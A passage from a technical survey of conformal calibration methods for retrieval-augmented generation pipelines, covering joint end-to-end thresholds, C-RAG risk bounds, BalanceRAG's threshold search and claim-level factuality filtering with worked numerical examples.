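TRAQ calibrates one threshold for passages and another for answers, and splits the error budget between them. A developer can instead treat the pipeline as a single program that turns a question into candidate answers, and calibrate only its final output, so that the whole error budget goes to one threshold.

### One threshold for the final answer

For a permitted error rate α, the procedure has five steps:

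1. Fix every part of the pipeline: the corpus, the retriever, the rule for keeping passages, the prompt, the generator and the number of responses. Use other questions for any tuning.
2. Run the complete pipeline on n fresh calibration questions. For each one, the generator writes 30 responses from whatever passages the retriever supplies.
3. Score the correct answer by the negative of its share of the responses. If no response is correct, the score is infinite.
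4. Take the score with rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, as the threshold τ.
5. For a new question, run the same pipeline and keep every answer that scores at or below τ.

Let S_i be the score of the correct answer to question i. The same fixed procedure produces every score, so if the questions are exchangeable, the scores are too. When τ is finite, the answer set misses the correct answer exactly when the new score exceeds τ, and the ranking argument gives

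P(the answer set contains no correct answer) = P(S_{n+1} > τ) ≤ α.

This one score reflects both retrieval and generation errors. A question on which both stages fail counts as one miss, so the proof needs no union bound. If the retriever misses the gold passage but the generator answers correctly, the question counts as a success, which TRAQ's proof does not allow. The generator can also read all the passages in one prompt, because calibration uses the same kind of prompt. The developer needs correct answers for the calibration questions but no gold passages.

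Suppose the retriever misses the gold passage for 24 of 300 calibration questions, but the generator still answers 10 of these correctly. For 8 more questions, the generator receives the gold passage, but none of its 30 responses is correct. Together with the 14 unanswered retrieval misses, these give 22 infinite scores. With α = 0.10 and no ties, the threshold is the 271st smallest score, which is the eighth largest of the 278 finite ones. The 29 permitted misses are the 22 questions with infinite scores, which no finite threshold could cover, and 7 whose correct answer was too rare among the responses.

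The method also works when the generator reads each passage separately, as in TRAQ. An answer's confidence is then the largest share of responses it receives for any single passage. Joint calibration recovers unused error budget, but it does not remove confident wrong answers generated from irrelevant passages.

Two recent papers, *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* and *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026), each calibrated a single threshold on the output of a complete pipeline to filter claims. The second includes the newer model GPT-6 Luna. Both used only 30 calibration questions at a time. At a 95% target, the required rank is 30, so the single worst question sets the threshold. Both averaged over 100 random splits, but every split reused the same 60 outputs. With 30 calibration questions, a 90% target and no ties, true coverage varies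 between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 5.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for 300 questions.

### When the pipeline never produces a correct answer

With 300 questions and α = 0.10, the pipeline can have up to 29 infinite scores. If it has 30, only 270 scores are finite, so the 271st smallest is infinite and every candidate is kept. That would guarantee coverage if the list of candidates were complete, but here the candidates are only the 30 responses, which contained no correct answer for a tenth of the calibration questions. The guarantee would hold only for a set of all possible answers, which no pipeline can return.

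If m of the n scores are infinite, the threshold is finite only when

α ≥ (m + 1)/(n + 1).

If 30 of 300 scores are infinite, the smallest usable α is 31/301, or 10.3%. If 60 are infinite, it is 20.3%. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) derive nearly the same limit in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, but they leave out the 1 added in the numerator. For 30 infinite scores, their formula gives 9.97%, so α = 0.10 appears usable, but no threshold satisfies their own calibration rule at that level.

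The limit also varies by chance. If a pipeline produces no correct response for 8% of questions in the long run, about one in eight calibration sets of 300 questions will contain 30 or more such questions.

Discarding these questions before calibrating limits the guarantee to questions the pipeline can answer. Suppose 60 of 300 questions have no correct response, and the developer calibrates on the other 240 with a 90% target. The answer sets will then cover about 90% of the questions the pipeline can answer, but only about 72% of all questions. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (2026) keeps such examples in the calibration set for this reason, whereas the TRAQ experiment excluded them.

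Sampling more responses can reduce the number of infinite scores. *SAFER* (2025) first calibrates the number of samples. For each candidate number, it computes an upper confidence bound on the share of questions without a correct sample, and it picks the smallest number whose bound is at most α. If the bound exceeds α even for the largest number, the method abstains.

Abstaining is of limited use when the base error rate is high. Suppose 80% of a pipeline's answers are wrong, and the developer permits a 20% error rate among the questions it answers. Even a perfect filter could then answer only 25 of every 100 questions, 20 correctly and 5 incorrectly. Real confidence scores are imperfect, so they allow fewer answers. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), the base error rate on an open-ended version of Natural Questions was 80%, and no configuration passed at α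 = 0.20. Better models help more directly by lowering the base error rate, which averaged 49% for Qwen2.5-3B and 36% for the 14B version across the paper's tasks.

### C-RAG: bounding the average risk

Coverage counts each answer set as a hit or a miss, but a developer may prefer a graded measure of error for summaries and descriptions. *C-RAG* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) computes an upper bound on a complete pipeline's average error, or "generation risk". Its experiments measure error as one minus ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that an output shares with a reference text.

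The bound applies to one configuration at a time, and a configuration has three settings:

- **Passages retrieved.** In the experiments, these are worked examples for the generator to imitate, each with an input and its output.
- **Answers generated.** The generator samples until it has this many.
- **Diversity threshold.** The pipeline rejects a new answer if its similarity to an earlier one exceeds this value.

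The risk of a set of answers is the risk of its best member, so generating more answers can lower the risk without helping the user identify the best one.

The developer runs a configuration on N calibration examples and computes the average risk, R̂. The upper bound, with confidence 1 − δ, is the smaller of the values of b above R̂ that solve these two equations:

N × [R̂ ln(R̂/b) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − b))] = ln(1/δ)

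e × P(Binomial(N, b) ≤ ⌈N R̂⌉) = δ

Each equation gives the highest the true average risk could be before a calibration average as low as R̂ became too unlikely. With N = 1,000, R̂ = 0.20 and δ = 0.10, the first gives 0.228 and the second 0.224, so the developer can be 90% confident that the true average risk is at most 0.224. With 300 examples, the bound would be about 0.25.

Kang and colleagues state the result as a bound on the risk of a single output, but their proof bounds only the average risk. Individual outputs can still have a risk close to 1, and they acknowledge that outputs with excessive risk can occur.

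#### The set of certified configurations

A developer usually wants to choose among configurations, and the one with the lowest calibration risk may rank first partly by luck. Kang and colleagues therefore test each configuration in a list against the hypothesis that its true risk exceeds a target α. The Bonferroni correction, the simplest for multiple tests, divides δ equally among the configurations. With 20 configurations and δ = 0.10, each must pass its test at the 0.005 level.

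For a target of 0.25 and 1,000 calibration examples, a configuration tested alone would pass with an average risk of 0.225. If it were one of 20 configurations tested, its average risk would have to be about 0.21 or lower. This stricter threshold gives 90% confidence that all certified configurations meet the target, so the developer can pick the cheapest one after seeing the results.

#### Does retrieval lower the bound?

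Kang and colleagues also prove that retrieval lowers the bound with high probability, but under much stronger assumptions. They assume that the language model is a transformer with one self-attention layer and that each retrieved example is a single token. The retriever must be better than chance at finding examples with the same correct output as the query, and its scores must not vary too much. The model must also predict better than chance and place some attention on the matching examples.

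For a large enough collection of examples, the probability that retrieval lowers the bound is at least

1 − p_t − 25/(16 N_rag),

where N_rag is the number of retrieved examples and p_t is a term that shrinks as the calibration set grows. With 15 retrieved examples, the last term is about 0.10.

Real language models have many layers, and their passages contain hundreds of tokens, so the theorem does not guarantee that retrieval will help them. The risk bound does not require the theorem's assumptions, so a developer can calculate it with and without retrieval and compare the two.

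#### Allowing for a bounded shift

C-RAG can also widen its bound to cover future inputs from a different distribution. The developer chooses a maximum Hellinger distance, ρ, between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If two topics each make up half of the calibration questions and the split later changes to 64% and 36%, the distance is 0.10. It is also 0.10 if 2% of future questions are of a kind that never occurs in the calibration distribution.

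Apart from allowances for sampling error, the shifted risk is at most

R̂ + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − R̂) + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) × s,

where s is the standard deviation of the risk across calibration examples. The second term covers inputs of a new kind, which might all have the maximum risk of 1. The last term covers a shift towards the harder calibration examples.

For the earlier example with 1,000 inputs and an average risk of 0.20, suppose that s is 0.20. The full formula, including the sampling allowances, gives these bounds at 90% confidence:

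| Largest shift allowed, ρ | Bound on average risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.54 |

Even with no shift, the formula gives 0.33 instead of 0.224, because the proof adds several separate allowances for sampling error. Choosing ρ is the larger difficulty, because a developer would need to know how much future questions will differ from the calibration questions, and the calibration data contain no information about that.

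#### The experiments

Kang and colleagues tested C-RAG with Llama-2-7B on four writing tasks: email subject lines, sentences that use given concepts, descriptions of data records and descriptions of restaurants. They compared four retrievers, which searched over 6 million documents from 30 public datasets.

The bounds stayed above the average risks measured on randomly drawn test sets, in some cases by only about 0.001. Retrieving more examples lowered the bound for all four retrievers and was more effective than generating more answers. To test the shift bound, the researchers reweighted the test examples so they could calculate the exact distance. The bound remained informative up to a distance of 0.2.

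None of the tasks in the C-RAG experiments was question answering, and ROUGE-L measures how closely an output's wording matches a reference, which doesn't establish whether the output is true. A developer could use C-RAG for factual questions by setting the risk to 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a correct one, but these experiments don't show how low the bound on that risk would be.

### BalanceRAG: choosing two thresholds together

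*BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) applies joint calibration to a pipeline that retrieves only when necessary. The generator first answers from its training alone, and the pipeline returns that answer if its uncertainty is at most t₁. Otherwise, the retriever supplies four passages and the generator answers again. The pipeline returns the new answer if its uncertainty is at most t₂ and otherwise abstains. By default, the uncertainty score measures how widely 20 sampled answers spread over different meanings.

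The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − δ, the error rate among answered questions is at most α. As explained earlier, a stricter threshold can raise this rate, so the usual conformal rule does not apply. BalanceRAG instead tests many pairs of thresholds.

#### Testing a grid of pairs

Each pair (t₁, t₂) is a point on a grid. For each pair, a program counts the calibration questions that the pipeline would answer, M, and the wrong answers among them, K. It then computes

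p = P(Binomial(M, α) ≤ K),

which is the chance of so few errors if the true error rate were exactly α. With α = 0.10, 400 answers and 28 errors, p is 0.023. A pair tested alone at δ = 0.10 could have up to 31 errors. If the developer tested 100 pairs with the Bonferroni correction, each would have to reach 0.001, which allows only 22.

The correction is wasteful because neighbouring pairs answer mostly the same questions. BalanceRAG therefore starts with one promising pair, chosen with 40% of the calibration questions, and gives it all of δ. If the pair passes on the remaining questions, its share of δ moves to the two neighbours that loosen one threshold by one step. A neighbour that passes hands its share on in the same way, while one that fails keeps its share. This example uses the method's default rule for dividing the shares and invented p-values:

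| Pair | Share of δ | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pair | 0.100 | 0.02 | Certified |
| t₁ one step looser | 0.050 | 0.03 | Certified |
| t₂ one step looser | 0.050 | 0.04 | Certified |
| Both one step looser | 0.033 | 0.06 | Not certified |

The shares never total more than δ. Until the method certifies its first unsafe pair, only safe pairs have passed on their shares, so the unsafe pairs together hold at most δ. By the union bound, the chance of certifying any unsafe pair is at most δ. This union bound covers the thresholds the developer might choose instead of the stages that might fail, so it divides δ and leaves the error budget undivided. With confidence 1 − δ, every certified pair is safe, so BalanceRAG can select the one that answers the most questions.

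#### Comparison with Bonferroni

Jia and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the pair, using Llama-3.1-8B, δ = 0.10 and 500 random splits of the data. The uncorrected method selects the pair that maximizes the number of questions answered while keeping the error rate on the calibration data below the target.

| Target error rate | Method | Error rate | Questions answered | Splits that met the target |
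|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Uncorrected | 10.2% | 81.2% | 40.2% |
| 10% | Bonferroni | 7.8% | 51.9% | 100% |
| 10% | BalanceRAG | 8.9% | 71.8% | 94.2% |
| 12% | Uncorrected | 12.3% | 93.5% | 34.8% |
| 12% | Bonferroni | 8.8% | 72.0% | 100% |
| 12% | BalanceRAG | 10.9% | 86.0% | 95.6% |

The uncorrected method missed the target in most splits, because it selects pairs whose calibration errors happen to be low. At the 10% target, BalanceRAG answered about 20 percentage points more questions than Bonferroni and still met the target in more than the required 90% of splits.

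#### Comparison with stage-by-stage calibration

The stage-by-stage baseline first finds a threshold at which the model's own answers meet the target, then finds one for the retrieval answers to the remaining questions. Each step uses half of δ. Requiring each stage to meet the target is stricter than necessary, because the user cares only about the combined error rate. Suppose the model alone answers 300 questions with 36 errors (12%), and retrieval answers 500 more with 30 errors (6%). A 10% target for each stage rules out the first threshold, even though the combined error rate is 8.25%.

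Jia and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the average number of correct answers returned in selected cases. The "always retrieve" pipeline runs a search for every question and abstains when its uncertainty exceeds a calibrated threshold.

| Dataset and model | Target error rate | Stage by stage | BalanceRAG | Always retrieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
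| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 11% | 1,028 | 1,643 | 1,390 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 1,849 | 2,288 | 2,036 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 2,434 | 2,727 | 2,652 |
| SQuAD v2, Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | no valid thresholds | 1,784 | 1,803 |
| SQuAD v2, Llama-3.2-3B | 15% | 1,744 | 1,745 | 1,755 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 698 | 709 | 734 |

On TriviaQA, BalanceRAG's joint calibration gave many more correct answers than the stage-by-stage method at strict error targets. With Llama-3.1-8B and an 11% target, the two methods had nearly the same error rate, 9.9% for BalanceRAG and 9.8% for the stage-by-stage method. On the other two datasets, the methods performed about equally where both found valid thresholds.

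The stage-by-stage method often found no valid thresholds at strict targets, but this may be a weakness of the implementation. In the published pseudocode, if the first stage accepts nothing, every question goes to retrieval. Always retrieving met the same targets in nearly all of these cases, so the stage-by-stage method should usually have met them too. The experiment probably recorded a failure whenever there was no valid threshold for the model answering without retrieval.

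Always retrieving also returned slightly more correct answers than BalanceRAG on SQuAD v2 and Natural Questions. The corpora contained only the datasets' own evidence passages, which made retrieval easier than in most applications. On SQuAD v2, retrieval cut Llama-3.1-8B's error rate from 32% to 12%, so there was little to gain by skipping it.

BalanceRAG's main advantage in such cases is efficiency, but the measured savings exclude the work of computing the uncertainty scores. Those scores require 20 sampled answers for each branch the pipeline uses, which could take more computation than the search BalanceRAG avoids.

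Jia and colleagues also added a limit on how often the pipeline retrieves, by requiring each pair to pass a second test. The reported results do not match this limit. With Llama-3.2-3B and a 20% limit, the pipeline answered 53.2% of questions without retrieval, so it must have searched for the other 46.8%. It answered only 12.8% after retrieval, which suggests that the experiment limited the share of questions answered after retrieval instead.

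Whether retrieval helps depends on how the developer judges correctness. On TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval reduced the error rate from 20.2% to 14.7% when an answer counted as correct if it was similar enough to the reference. When a language model judged the answers, retrieval raised the error rate from 12.8% to 26.9%. Developers can recalibrate BalanceRAG for either criterion, but its guarantee doesn't establish which criterion is more accurate.

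### What joint calibration gives up

Joint calibration is usually less conservative because it measures the failures of the complete pipeline directly. The gain depends on how much of the error budget the stages leave unused, which was only about one percentage point in the first version of the TRAQ experiment.

The single guarantee does not show which stage caused the errors. A 10% error rate could come entirely from the retriever missing passages or entirely from the generator misreading them, and the developer would need to improve whichever stage is at fault. The developer can label the gold passages for the calibration questions that failed and count the errors from each stage, but those counts do not guarantee how often each error will occur on future questions.

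Kotte proposes a joint method that still checks every stage. For each calibration example, it takes the maximum of the stage scores, then computes one threshold from these maximums. The maximum is at or below the threshold exactly when every stage score is, so a single quantile guarantees that all stages succeed. For TRAQ, the developer would first need to put passage and answer scores on a common scale, since an inner product of 70 and a response share of 0.10 are not comparable.

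In the three-stage pipeline for names in news text, this method reached 96.4% joint coverage at a 90% target, compared with 93.4% for equal error budgets, with sets of the same size. At an 80% target, however, it reached only 76.6%, while equal budgets reached 88.7%. A basic flaw is that the scores measure the models' confidence in their own predictions instead of in the correct labels. All these rates therefore measure how often confidence passed a threshold, not how often the outputs were correct.

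The choice of scale also affects how errors are distributed across the stages. *Sequential Conformal Calibration under Recursive Selection* (2026) objects that a joint maximum controls only the overall error rate and lets an arbitrary choice of weights determine each stage's rate. This matters if one kind of error is worse than another. A legal search tool, for example, might need a firm limit on how often it misses documents, even if the generator could often answer without them.

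For ranked search results, Xu and colleagues choose the thresholds for both stages together but keep a separate risk limit for each. The first stage's limit holds for a calibration set of any size, while the second's holds only approximately, with the approximation improving as the set grows.

Joint calibration also ties the threshold to one exact version of the pipeline. If the retriever is replaced, TRAQ needs only a new passage threshold, but end-to-end calibration also requires regenerating all 9,000 calibration responses because the generator's input has changed. The labelled answers remain usable if the facts have not changed.

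## Guarantees for long answers made of many claims

The methods so far return short answers, such as the name of an actor. Extending them to paragraphs, by returning a set that contains a fully correct paragraph 90% of the time, would rarely be practical. If a paragraph makes 20 claims and each independently has a 95% chance of being correct, the paragraph has only a 36% chance of being free of errors. Grouping responses by meaning would not help, because two paragraphs seldom make exactly the same claims. Thirty sampled paragraphs would form close to 30 clusters of one, and none would look more reliable than another. A user would have to check every claim in every paragraph in the set to find the correct one.

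Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, proposed returning a single text with its doubtful claims deleted. The text represents the set of possibilities compatible with it, and it is correct exactly when that set contains the truth. For example, "Judy Garland was born in Minnesota" is compatible with every town in that state, so leaving out the town has the same effect as adding towns to a prediction set.

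### Deleting claims below a threshold

Claim filtering in a RAG pipeline has four steps:

1. A language model splits the generated answer into short claims that make sense on their own.
2. A scoring program compares each claim c with the retrieved passages and gives it a support score s(c), which is higher for better-supported claims.
3. The filter deletes every claim that scores at or below a threshold τ.
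4. A language model merges the remaining claims into readable text.

To set the threshold, the developer runs the pipeline on n calibration questions and labels every claim in the answers as correct or incorrect. For answer i, the developer records the highest score of any incorrect claim:

V_i = max {s(c) : c is an incorrect claim in answer i},

with V_i = −∞ if the answer has no incorrect claims. This is the lowest threshold at which every kept claim in that answer is correct. The threshold τ is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest of the n values. By the usual ranking argument, the value for a new answer is at most τ with probability at least 1 − α. The filter then deletes all of that answer's incorrect claims, so

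P(every kept claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose a user asks about the 1954 version of *A Star Is Born* and the generator's answer makes five claims, with these invented scores:

| Claim | Score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Judy Garland and James Mason star in the film | 0.91 | Yes |
| George Cukor directed it | 0.84 | Yes |
| Garland won an Academy Award for it | 0.62 | No |
| Sidney Luft produced it | 0.55 | Yes |
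| It runs for 90 minutes | 0.20 | No |

If this were a calibration answer, its value would be 0.62. Suppose instead that it is new, and that the 271st smallest of 300 calibration values is 0.70 and the 241st is 0.58. With a 90% target, the threshold is 0.70 and the filter keeps the first two claims. Both are correct, but the filter also deletes the true claim about Luft. With an 80% target, the threshold is 0.58, so the filter keeps the claim about the award too, and the answer counts as a failure.

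The guarantee applies to whole answers, so an answer with one incorrect claim out of 20 counts as a failure, just as one with 20 incorrect claims does. Mohri and Hashimoto also describe a version that accepts an answer if a chosen fraction of its claims is correct, but they found little benefit from it.

Because an empty answer counts as a success, a filter can meet its target even when the generator is always wrong, whereas an answer set succeeds only if it contains a correct answer that the generator wrote.

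The proof also assumes that the final merging step neither adds nor removes claims, and that a text is factual if and only if all its claims are. The second assumption can be too simple for a chain of reasoning, where deleting one step may leave the next unsupported. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the kept claims to be coherent as well as factual.

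Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 without retrieval. They scored each claim by the number of times it recurred in five other sampled answers. On biographies, filtering raised the share of answers without errors from roughly a quarter to about 80% and kept around half of the claims.

### Conformal-RAG

Retrieved passages offer another source of evidence for the score. Feng, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Response Quality Assessment for Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Conditional Conformal Factuality*, use them in a method called Conformal-RAG. For each passage d, the method multiplies the passage's cosine similarity to the question q by its similarity to the claim, and takes the highest product:

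s(c) = max(0, max over d of sim(q, d) × sim(c, d)).

A claim gets a high score only if some passage is close to both the claim and the question. A claim about Lady Gaga might have a similarity of 0.9 to a passage on the 2018 film. If that passage has a similarity of only 0.4 to the question about the 1954 film, the product is 0.36.

Feng and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how soon one can take Tylenol after a cocktail. One claim in the answer, that there is no exact waiting time for alcohol metabolism, is true but does not help the user much. It scored 0.231, below the threshold of 0.257 for a 75% target, so the filter removed it. Another claim, that a small amount of alcohol is usually safe with the drug according to Britain's National Health Service, scored 0.472 and stayed. Filtering by this score therefore removes some true claims for being off topic, which the guarantee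 does not require.

Similarity is a weak test of whether a passage supports a claim, however. "Garland won an Academy Award" closely resembles a passage in which Garland is nominated and loses. Calibration protects the guarantee by raising the threshold above the scores of such claims, but this also removes true claims with similar scores.

The experiments used GPT-4o as the generator and four datasets:

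- **FActScore** asks for biographies.
- **PopQA** and **HotpotQA** contain questions that Wikipedia can answer.
- **MedLFQA** contains medical questions from five smaller datasets.

The baseline was Mohri and Hashimoto's filter with confidence scores from the language model alone. At an 85% target on FActScore, Conformal-RAG removed 8.9% of the claims, and the baseline removed 86.8%. Feng and colleagues report that, for question answering, Conformal-RAG kept up to 60% more claims than the baseline at the same target. Both methods generally met their targets.

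The better score may not explain all of this difference. Feng and colleagues note that at lower targets the filter could keep almost every claim, because answers based on retrieved documents contained fewer errors before filtering. If at least 85% of answers have no incorrect claims, a filter with an 85% target needs to delete almost nothing, whichever score it uses. The baseline relied on the model's own knowledge, so the comparison does not separate the benefit of the score from that of retrieval.

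#### A guarantee for each group

An average guarantee can hold even if the filter often fails on one topic. Conformal-RAG therefore also has a group-conditional version, which calibrates a separate threshold for each group of questions. The guarantee then holds within every group, but the pipeline must identify which group a new question belongs to.

Feng and colleagues treated PopQA, HotpotQA and each of the five parts of MedLFQA as separate groups, and supplied the group labels at test time. Both Conformal-RAG and the baseline came close to the target in every medical group, but the baseline varied more and fell slightly short on LiveQA at targets below 80%. Another method adapts the threshold to each question, but Feng and colleagues considered it nearly impractical because it solves a new optimisation problem every time.

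### Tests with a perfect retriever

*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined claim filtering under the assumption that retrieval always succeeds. Every question came with a reference text meant to be sufficient to answer it. This was the Wikipedia page of the person asked about for FActScore, and the annotated long answer for Natural Questions. For MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-5 nano wrote a summary of the mathematics each problem requires. Any failure in these experiments therefore comes from the generator, the filter or the calibration, and a real retriever would add its own errors.

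The reference texts helped the generators. On biographies of lesser-known people, Qwen3-4B with a reference did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. The remaining experiments all gave the generator the reference and measured how much of its answer remained after filtering.

#### Measuring emptiness and usefulness

Chen and colleagues argue that the usual measure, the share of answers with no unsupported claim, gives a filter a high score for deleting everything, so they add four measures. In the table's invented example, 80 of 100 answers contain enough correct information to answer the question before filtering. The filter deletes every claim in 60 answers, and 36 of the other 40 contain only supported claims. After filtering, 20 answers still contain enough information.

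| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality (the usual measure) | Answers with no unsupported claim, including empty ones | 96% |
| Non-empty rate | Answers that keep at least one claim | 40% |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers with no unsupported claim | 90% |
| Sufficient correctness | Filtered answers with enough correct information to answer the question | 20% |
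| Conditional sufficient correctness | The same, as a share of the answers that had enough before filtering | 25% |

The conditional measure separates the filter's deletions from gaps in the generator's original answer. Chen and colleagues report that it always matched or exceeded plain sufficient correctness. Their formulas guarantee this result because both measures have the same numerator and the conditional measure's denominator is no larger. The comparison is therefore uninformative, though the conditional measure's value is still useful.

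#### Empty answers at high targets

At high targets, every scoring method that Chen and colleagues compared on FActScore kept only a limited share of the correct claims. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* gives detailed figures for a pipeline with an ordinary retriever and a single search. It used Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA with Conformal-RAG's score. The published rates divide the answers as follows:

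| Filter | Empty | Only supported claims | At least one unsupported claim | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 61.7% | 38.3% | 100% |
| 90% target | 38.9% | 50.8% | 10.3% | 41.3% |
| 95% target | 79.0% | 17.2% | 3.7% | 11.1% |

The 95% filter met its target, since 96.3% of the answers contained no unsupported claim. But most of those answers were empty, and the share of questions with a usable, fully supported answer fell from 61.7% to 17.2%. The small calibration set probably made this worse. The worst of its 30 answers sets the threshold, so one high-scoring false claim can raise it enough to empty most of the answers.

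The problem remains with a newer generator. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* filters claims after several searches. With GPT-6 Luna and the same target, the filter left any text in the answers to only 17% of the questions from Natural Questions.

#### Small models as scorers

A score that better separates correct claims from incorrect ones lets the filter meet its target with fewer deletions. Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of scorer. One prompts a language model to rate each claim against the reference. The other is an entailment model, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies another. They tested one entailment model that reads the whole reference at once and another that compares the claim with each sentence of the reference and combines the results.

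On FActScore, the entailment model that read the whole reference matched or outperformed the language models, although it has only 184 million parameters. It was trained on almost exactly the task the filter performs, which may be why size mattered so little. On MATH, language models kept more correct claims and left fewer answers empty, with similar factuality.

Chen and colleagues report a more than 100-fold saving in computation. For a single rating, their estimates for processing 2,000 tokens give a saving of about 29-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b and 67-fold compared with Qwen3-8B. The 100-fold figure would fit a language model that rates each claim five times, as in some of the experiments.

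Larger language models were not reliably better scorers. Performance improved with size among the Llama models, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, sometimes beat larger ones. Giving the scorer the reference text helped, as did averaging several ratings. Asking for explicit reasoning or highlighted evidence did not help consistently. Numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no ratings, presumably because yes-or-no scores allow very few distinct thresholds.

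#### Calibration data from another model

Chen and colleagues then deliberately broke exchangeability. They filtered answers from small open models using thresholds from two calibration sets. One contained Mohri and Hashimoto's 50 hand-labelled examples, which GPT-4 had generated. The other contained answers from the same model as the test, to 50 questions from the same dataset.

With the GPT-4 examples, factuality often fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop on MATH was large. Some entailment scorers still met the target with Qwen3-4B, but they deleted many more correct claims. This robustness did not hold with Llama-3.2-3B or SmolLM2-360M.

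The threshold depends on the scores of incorrect claims. If a small model's mistakes score higher than GPT-4's, a threshold set using GPT-4's answers will fail to remove them. Differences in labeling may also have contributed. Mohri and Hashimoto had checked claims using Google, while Chen and colleagues checked them against the reference text. A true claim that the reference text does not mention could therefore count as correct in calibration and incorrect in the test, so the experiment may not isolate the effect of changing the generator.

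#### False claims inserted into the answer

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues inserted false claims, which they call distractors, into the generator's output. In RAG research, "distractors" often means irrelevant passages that mislead the generator. GPT-5 nano rewrote a correct claim as a plausible falsehood, for example by changing "George Cukor directed the film" to "Vincente Minnelli directed the film". A second prompt checked that a language model might plausibly have invented the new claim, and the program tried again if not. The reference text did not change, so the experiment imitates a generator that hallucinates more often than it did during calibration. It does not directly test the effect of misleading passages in the corpus.

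The researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the correct claims in the test answers with false ones and left the calibration set unchanged. Factuality dropped sharply as the share rose, and on MATH it fell quickly even at 10%. Long answers are especially vulnerable because an answer fails if even one false claim gets past the filter. Suppose an answer has 20 correct claims and the filter catches each false replacement with a probability of 80%, independently of the others. It would catch every replacement 64% of the time if 10% of the claims (two) were replaced, but only 33% of the time if 25% (five) were.

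A developer who expects such errors could also add false claims to the calibration answers. Chen and colleagues tested this with a 25% replacement rate in the test set. When the rate in the calibration set was 10%, factuality remained well below the target. A 25% rate brought it back to the target, and a 50% rate made the filter stricter than necessary. In practice, the developer would not know the right rate.

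Matching the shares restores the guarantee because calibration and test answers are exchangeable again. It also leaves more answers empty, because plausible false claims often score high. In the film example, suppose the claim about Minnelli scores 0.80, which raises the answer's calibration value from 0.62 to 0.80. If the same happens in many calibration answers, the threshold might rise from 0.70 to 0.88. The filter would then delete the true claim about Cukor, which scores 0.84, and empty any answer whose highest-scoring claim is at or below 0.88. Recalibration can only move the threshold, so keeping more text requires a score that separates true claims from plausible false ones.

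### Support and truth

These experiments have used different definitions of "correct." *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as faithful if the retrieved text implies it and factual if it is objectively true. If a retrieved passage wrongly states that Garland won an Academy Award for *A Star Is Born*, a claim that repeats the error is faithful and passes a test of whether the retrieved text supports it. The true claim that Sidney Luft produced the film fails the same test if the passages do not say who produced it.

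Fadeeva and colleagues estimate the probability that a claim is true by combining the two cases:

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful).

Suppose that a claim has a 90% chance of being faithful, and that 95% of faithful claims and 40% of unfaithful ones are true. The claim then has an 89.5% chance of being true. In a less reliable corpus, where only 70% of faithful claims are true, the chance falls to 67%, although the evidence supports the claim just as strongly.

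Faithfulness and factuality also require different checks. *Listen to the Context* (2025) checks faithfulness against the passages that the pipeline retrieved. To check factuality, it searches a knowledge base separately for evidence on each claim.

The guarantee of a claim filter applies to whichever property the calibration labels record:

| Study | Who labels the claims | What counts as correct |
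|---|---|---|
| Mohri and Hashimoto | The researchers, using Google | Factual or subjective claims, so the label is close to truth |
| Feng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Factual claims, judged from the reference answer and the retrieved documents |
| *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | The same model that wrote the answer | Supported claims, judged from the reference answer and the retrieved evidence |
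| Chen and colleagues, biographies | GPT-5 nano | Claims that the reference text supports |
| Chen and colleagues, other datasets | GPT-5 nano | Claims that the reference text supports or that match the known answer |

If calibration labels record only whether the passages support a claim, a filter can meet a 95% target while repeating every error in the corpus. Labels that record whether the claim is true avoid this, even if the score still measures only support, because false claims from false passages then count as incorrect in calibration and raise the threshold. This works as long as false passages are no more common or convincing in use than they were in calibration. An attacker who plants passages can break that condition.

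Automatic labels add their own errors. Fadeeva and colleagues labelled claims with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web, then reviewed by hand every claim labelled false or unverifiable. About 90% of the "true" labels were correct, but only about 40% of the "false" or "unverifiable" ones were. On answers from one Llama model, the review raised the labels' overall accuracy from 78% to 91%. Labelling true claims as false raises the threshold, so the filter deletes more than it needs to. The threshold can be too low when false claims are labelled true, and users will then see errors more often than the target suggests.

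People also disagree about these labels. Chen and colleagues found that, on 200 claims from biographies, GPT-5 nano agreed with one graduate student on 76.5% of the claims and with another on 77.0%, while the two students agreed with each other on only 73.0%. A filter that meets a 95% target when the model labels the claims could fall well short of it when either student labels them.

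## Pipelines that retrieve more than once

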